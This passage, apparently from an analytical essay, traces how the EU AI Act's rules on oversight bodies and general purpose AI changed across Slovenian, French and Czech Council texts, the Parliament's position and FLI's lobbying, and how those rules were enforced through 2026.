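In Article 70, the negotiators left "AI Board/Office" in brackets because they had not decided which body would oversee the law. The Commission had proposed to chair the Board itself. In April, the co-rapporteurs made the Board independent and asked it to settle disputes between national authorities. By autumn, they wanted to replace it with an independent AI Office.

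On 9 November, the 14 shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for the other political groups, broadly supported the plan. But the EPP and part of Renew did not want a full EU agency, according to eco.

A month later, issue 19 covered the idea only through the European Digital SME Alliance's opinion. The Alliance thought an Office could advise on standards and on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under official supervision, and wanted small firms on its advisory board. The Future of Life Institute summary describes the Alliance as "welcoming the replacement" of the Board, without mentioning that the Parliament was still negotiating this proposal. A reader could easily have thought the matter was settled, even though the issue's first item reported that the Council had strengthened the Board.

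The final law has both an AI Office and a Board, but the Office is part of the Commission rather than independent. In a June 2026 issue, Uuk calls it "The European Commission's AI Office". The Board remained the forum for national governments. Uuk reported in June 2024 that senior delegates from every member state had met to prepare its work, and that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, had attended as an observer. The Greens had wanted the Supervisor to run the Board's secretariat and oversee large companies.

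### The vote slips to June 2023

The Parliament originally hoped to vote on a final text in November 2022, according to Global Data Review's *Lawmakers stake their positions on AI Act*, and CCIA expected negotiations with the governments to take place that year. By 5 July, Simmons & Simmons was warning in *EU AI Act* (2022) that the autumn date for the Parliament's position could slip. In mid-November, the negotiators were preparing for their thirteenth technical meeting and still had not agreed on the wording of the definition of AI.

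IMCO and LIBE voted on 11 May 2023, a year to the day after they debated the draft report. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* gives the result as 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions. The committees adopted several of the demands that the rights groups had made in 2022. The European Parliament press release lists bans on predictive policing based on location, profiling or past crimes, and on emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education.

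Biometric recognition remained in dispute until the end. The EPP tried to let police use live identification in some situations. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* describes the group arguing over this with S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left on 13 June. The next day, the full Parliament rejected the EPP's changes and adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act*. The Council had been waiting six months for Parliament's position.

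## The dispute over general purpose AI

The Council changed its position on general purpose AI twice in the year before it adopted the general approach. Slovenia proposed exempting the developers of these systems from almost all of the law. France wanted to give them some of the duties that applied to high-risk systems, and Czechia then left the Commission to decide how such duties would work. FLI campaigned for developers to carry most of the responsibility.

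The Commission had based its tiers on how a system was used, which left a gap for systems with many uses, and the presidencies were trying to fill it. Williams reported in *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI* that companies could use GPT-3, a language model from the American developer OpenAI, for chatbots, summaries or marketing copy. If a customer used such a model for a high-risk purpose, neither the developer nor the customer could easily meet all the legal requirements alone.

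### One recruitment tool under three texts

Mozilla's November 2022 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence Act* illustrates the problem with two imaginary companies. Company A asks job applicants for writing samples and wants to summarise them with company B's language model. B sells access to the model as an online service, so A can send text and receive results but cannot inspect the model or its training data. A also fine-tunes the model, training it further on samples and summaries from earlier applicants.

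Mozilla treated this as a high-risk use because hiring was on the Commission's list. A might have argued under the Czech filter that a summary was "purely accessory" to its decision. If the use was high-risk, the three presidencies would have divided the duties as follows.

| Text | Company B, the model's developer | Company A, the recruiter | When B would be exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia, November 2021 | None | All high-risk requirements | Always |
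| France, May 2022 | Some high-risk requirements; information for A | All high-risk requirements | If it ruled out high-risk uses in good faith, or was a small or medium-sized company |
| Czechia, September 2022 | High-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them; information for A | All high-risk requirements | As in France's text, with tighter conditions |

Slovenia proposed a new Article 52a in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). Under it, selling or using a general purpose system would not by itself bring anyone under the law. Anyone who used the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider. The same rule would apply to open-source systems.

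Company A would therefore have had to document the data and design of a model it could not see. Article 52a did not oblige B to help, and B might have considered the information a trade secret. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, criticised the article in an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. According to Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022), she did welcome that the article clearly covered companies like A even if they had not substantially modified the system.

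On 13 May, France replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c in the Council of the European Union's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022). Article 4b applied to any general purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. Company B would have had to manage risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation, write instructions, and meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It would have assessed its own compliance. Company A's fine-tuning would not have released B from any of these obligations.

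France left human oversight and record-keeping off B's list. Edwards told Williams that oversight would be extremely hard for a developer to provide, and that customers could do little about it on their own. She also thought trade secret protection could make B's duty to share information almost useless.

B could have avoided Article 4b by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it acted in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. A would then have been in the same position as under Slovenia's text, except that it would also have been ignoring B's instructions.

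The Council of the European Union's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), which Czechia circulated on 23 September, extended B's requirements to the whole high-risk chapter. But they would take effect only through an implementing act, which the Commission had to adopt within 18 months of the law's entry into force. The Commission would first assess the likely impact and could then adapt the requirements to what was technically feasible, so B's eventual obligations were still unknown in the autumn of 2022.

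Czechia also tightened the exceptions. France had exempted developers that excluded "any" high-risk uses, which might have meant just one, and Czechia changed "any" to "all". Developers now had to respond proportionately to any misuse they learned of, rather than act on "statistically significant trends" of misuse, as France had required. Larger companies could no longer use small partner firms to claim the exemption for small businesses.

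### FLI's campaign

FLI had warned about the gap in a public consultation in August 2021, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). At the parliamentary hearing on 21 March 2022, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, asked that general purpose systems meet at least the requirements of Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. He argued that exempting them would shift liability from American and Chinese developers to the European companies that used their systems.

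Jones reported for FLI that other speakers agreed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said it made sense to test a system once, at its source, rather than at many smaller companies. Catelijne Muller, president of ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, compared general purpose AI to chemicals, whose makers have some responsibility even though they may not know every use. Jones ended his account by recommending Uuk's newsletter to readers who wanted to follow the Act.

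In May, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out its own versions of Articles 3 and 4a to 4c in a position paper, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), with Uuk as the contact. The paper's main argument was that hundreds of products may depend on one model, so a single flaw can affect them all. Its example was the anti-Muslim bias researchers had found in a general purpose system. A small company might discover such a bias only after building a product on the model.

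Under FLI's text, company B would have had to meet Article 15 in full and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible. It would also have had to look for foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and enter its system in the EU database. A notified body would have inspected B's documents and quality management before the system went on sale.

FLI also lobbied in person. Shortly before France published its text, Uuk presented the proposals at a workshop that FLI and Edwards ran for parliamentary assistants. On 30 May he and Kris Shrishak, a technology fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, made the case in Euractiv. Their article, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022), began with a language model that Meta had released to researchers while admitting that the model tended to produce toxic language.

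Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's op-ed on GPAI* (2022) reproduces the op-ed's recommendation to treat developers as providers and companies that applied their systems as users. This rule was simpler than the one in FLI's position paper, under which a company that adapted a system could become a second provider. Company A would have been only a user under the op-ed's rule, but probably a provider under the paper's. The paper's rule makes more sense here, because Company B cannot check the data that Company A adds.

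On 1 June FLI announced the French text under the headline "France backs major FLI position". The headline was fair on the main question, since France had brought developers into the law. But Jones did not mention that developers could opt out by excluding high-risk uses, that smaller companies were exempt, or that France had chosen self-assessment over the outside inspection FLI wanted. France's definition was also narrower, because it covered systems that the provider intended for general functions, while FLI's covered any system able to perform them.

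Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's co-rapporteurs, told Williams that France had improved on Slovenia's text, but not enough. He objected to the self-assessment and the exemption for smaller companies, and wanted general purpose systems to meet every requirement in the Act.

FLI was probably one of several sources of pressure on France, but it is hard to tell how much influence it had. The two definitions list nearly the same examples, from image and speech recognition to translation, which might suggest copying. However, FLI noted that Axel Voss had already proposed a version of its definition in the Parliament, and that several governments had suggested changes to Slovenia's article.

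### Open source and the industry's objections

France and Czechia explicitly included open-source systems, which developers release for anyone to use. In August, Alex Engler, a research fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, objected to this in Brookings' *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022). He argued that the law would already cover anyone who used an open model for hiring or in a dangerous product. He thought regulating the release as well would mainly expose developers to legal claims, for instance from a company that wanted to blame them for its own failed product.

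Engler expected developers to release fewer open models as a result, leaving large technology companies with more power and outside researchers with fewer models to study. One model he had in mind was Bloom, which more than 900 researchers helped build on a French government supercomputer. The article disclosed that Google donates to Brookings, but Engler was arguing partly against the dominance of such companies.

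Engler did not think the Council's exceptions would help. The exception for research would not cover a model that developers wanted people to use, and developers cannot stop misuse of a model people have already downloaded. The second point is a good one because the Council's opt-out depended on developers acting against misuse. But he overlooked the exemption for small and medium-sized companies, which could have protected many open-source developers, though perhaps not large institutes or informal groups of volunteers.

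Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, disagreed with him on Twitter. According to VentureBeat's *EU AI Act's possible open-source regulation sparks Twitter debate* (2022), she argued that only the people who collect training data can document it thoroughly. She also asked what would happen when private individuals downloaded a model and flooded websites with toxic content, since no company would be selling a product that the law could regulate.

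Engler told VentureBeat that malicious users could still do harm with a well-made model, and that developers could release it outside the EU. He had the better argument on malicious use, because the high-risk requirements aimed to make systems reliable, not to control who used them. Bender was more convincing on documentation. Mozilla suggested a compromise that addressed both concerns by exempting open-source developers that were not selling a commercial service, provided they published the information downstream companies would need.

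The software industry wanted general purpose AI excluded from the law entirely. BSA (2022), a trade association for business software companies, led a joint statement by ten associations on 27 September, four days after the Czech text. They argued that including these systems would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI, damage open-source development and slow the use of AI in Europe.

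In June, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of another trade association, DigitalEurope, had made an argument similar to Williams's. She said that most customers would not use general purpose AI for high-risk purposes, and that some estimates put the cost of compliance for a single piece of software at €100,000 to €300,000.

The associations' concern about low-risk uses was reasonable, because almost any language model "may be used" in a high-risk way. But developers could exclude high-risk customers, and under the Czech text the Commission could drop requirements that were not feasible. Returning to the Commission's original approach would have left company A with requirements it could not meet.

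Mozilla thought the Czech text was too easy on developers, because a large company could avoid responsibility with a sentence in its instructions and might then lobby the Commission over the implementing act, away from public scrutiny. Mozilla proposed that the developer handle risk management, technical design and the conformity assessment, while the company deploying the tool tested it in realistic conditions and arranged human oversight. This division is more workable than making either company responsible for everything, because it matches what each knows and controls.

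### How Uuk covered his employer's cause

On 29 November, the Mozilla Foundation held the online debate that Uuk summarised in issue 19. Melissa Heikkilä, the journalist whose readers FLI had invited to try Uuk's newsletter that spring, moderated it. Uuk's summary kept close to the organiser's own account, Mozilla Foundation (2022), but left out the speakers' names. The criticism it reported of the product-safety model came from Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the Parliament who was negotiating the law, and the call for investment in computing came from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models.

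Uuk made three other choices, none of which helped FLI's campaign. He left out the argument closest to FLI's own, that large developers benefit when smaller companies downstream have to do the compliance work. He kept the point that open source enables innovation, which FLI's position paper had not mentioned. More surprisingly for a newsletter about legislation, he omitted Mozilla's forecast that the Parliament would probably take a different position from the Council on general purpose AI.

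The same is true of his one sentence on general purpose AI in the general approach. He reported that the Council would address these systems through implementing acts, but did not mention that developers could still avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* later called this a loophole, and anyone using the newsletter to promote FLI's position would have had good reason to include it.

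The newsletter also leaves out ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November, the second day of the period covered by issue 19. ChatGPT would have given FLI a vivid example of general purpose AI, and a campaigner would probably have mentioned it. But leaving it out was reasonable for a digest of legislative news, because it had not yet affected the negotiations. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that its popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023.

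The selection of documents gives more cause for doubt. Issue 19's only outside document devoted to general purpose AI came from an organisation that, like FLI, wanted to regulate it. On 2 December, Allied for Startups' *AI Act & startups* (2022) warned that the final Czech text would apply most of the law's requirements to "very broadly defined" general purpose AI. Uuk did not include this article, although it was published in the same fortnight.

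One missing article is weak evidence of bias, especially since Uuk gave space to industry complaints on other subjects. Issue 19 is also a poor guide to how he covered the French text in May, when he was promoting FLI's alternative to it. The issue names FLI as the publisher in its opening sentence but does not mention that FLI was campaigning on general purpose AI.

The newsletter's companion website caused a clearer problem. The site's name, EU Artificial Intelligence Act, could easily pass for official, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) posted its position paper, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), there. A VentureBeat reporter, apparently mistaking the lobbyist's proposal for the law, then presented a description from the paper, "a wide range of possible uses, both intended and unintended by the developers", as the definition in the Act itself. FLI's main website has another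 version of the paper, but VentureBeat's wording matches only the one on the companion site.

### The final rules and their enforcement

In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate rules for "foundation models", its term for models that others build products on. Uuk argues that by then ChatGPT had made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". That December, negotiators combined the Parliament's approach with the Council's. The final law puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models whether or not customers use the models for high-risk purposes.

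Providers of general purpose AI models must prepare technical documentation, give downstream companies the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers need only the copyright policy and the training summary, unless their model poses a "systemic risk", such as enabling large-scale cyberattacks. Providers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, must also evaluate the models, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

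Developers can no longer avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses, which is a gain for FLI's side. Open-source developers received much of the relief that Engler and Mozilla had wanted, but not for the most capable models. FLI did not get the compulsory inspection by a notified body that it wanted. Providers can instead show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

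The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In a September 2025 issue, Uuk reported concerns that OpenAI's GPT-5 did not comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes, take a model off the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

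By November 2026, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reported in issue 115. Civil society groups were meanwhile urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

The rules for the two companies in Mozilla's example are now almost the reverse of what Slovenia proposed. If company B released a new commercial model today, it would immediately have to provide documentation to the authorities and information to company A, but company A's high-risk duties do not begin until 2 December 2027.
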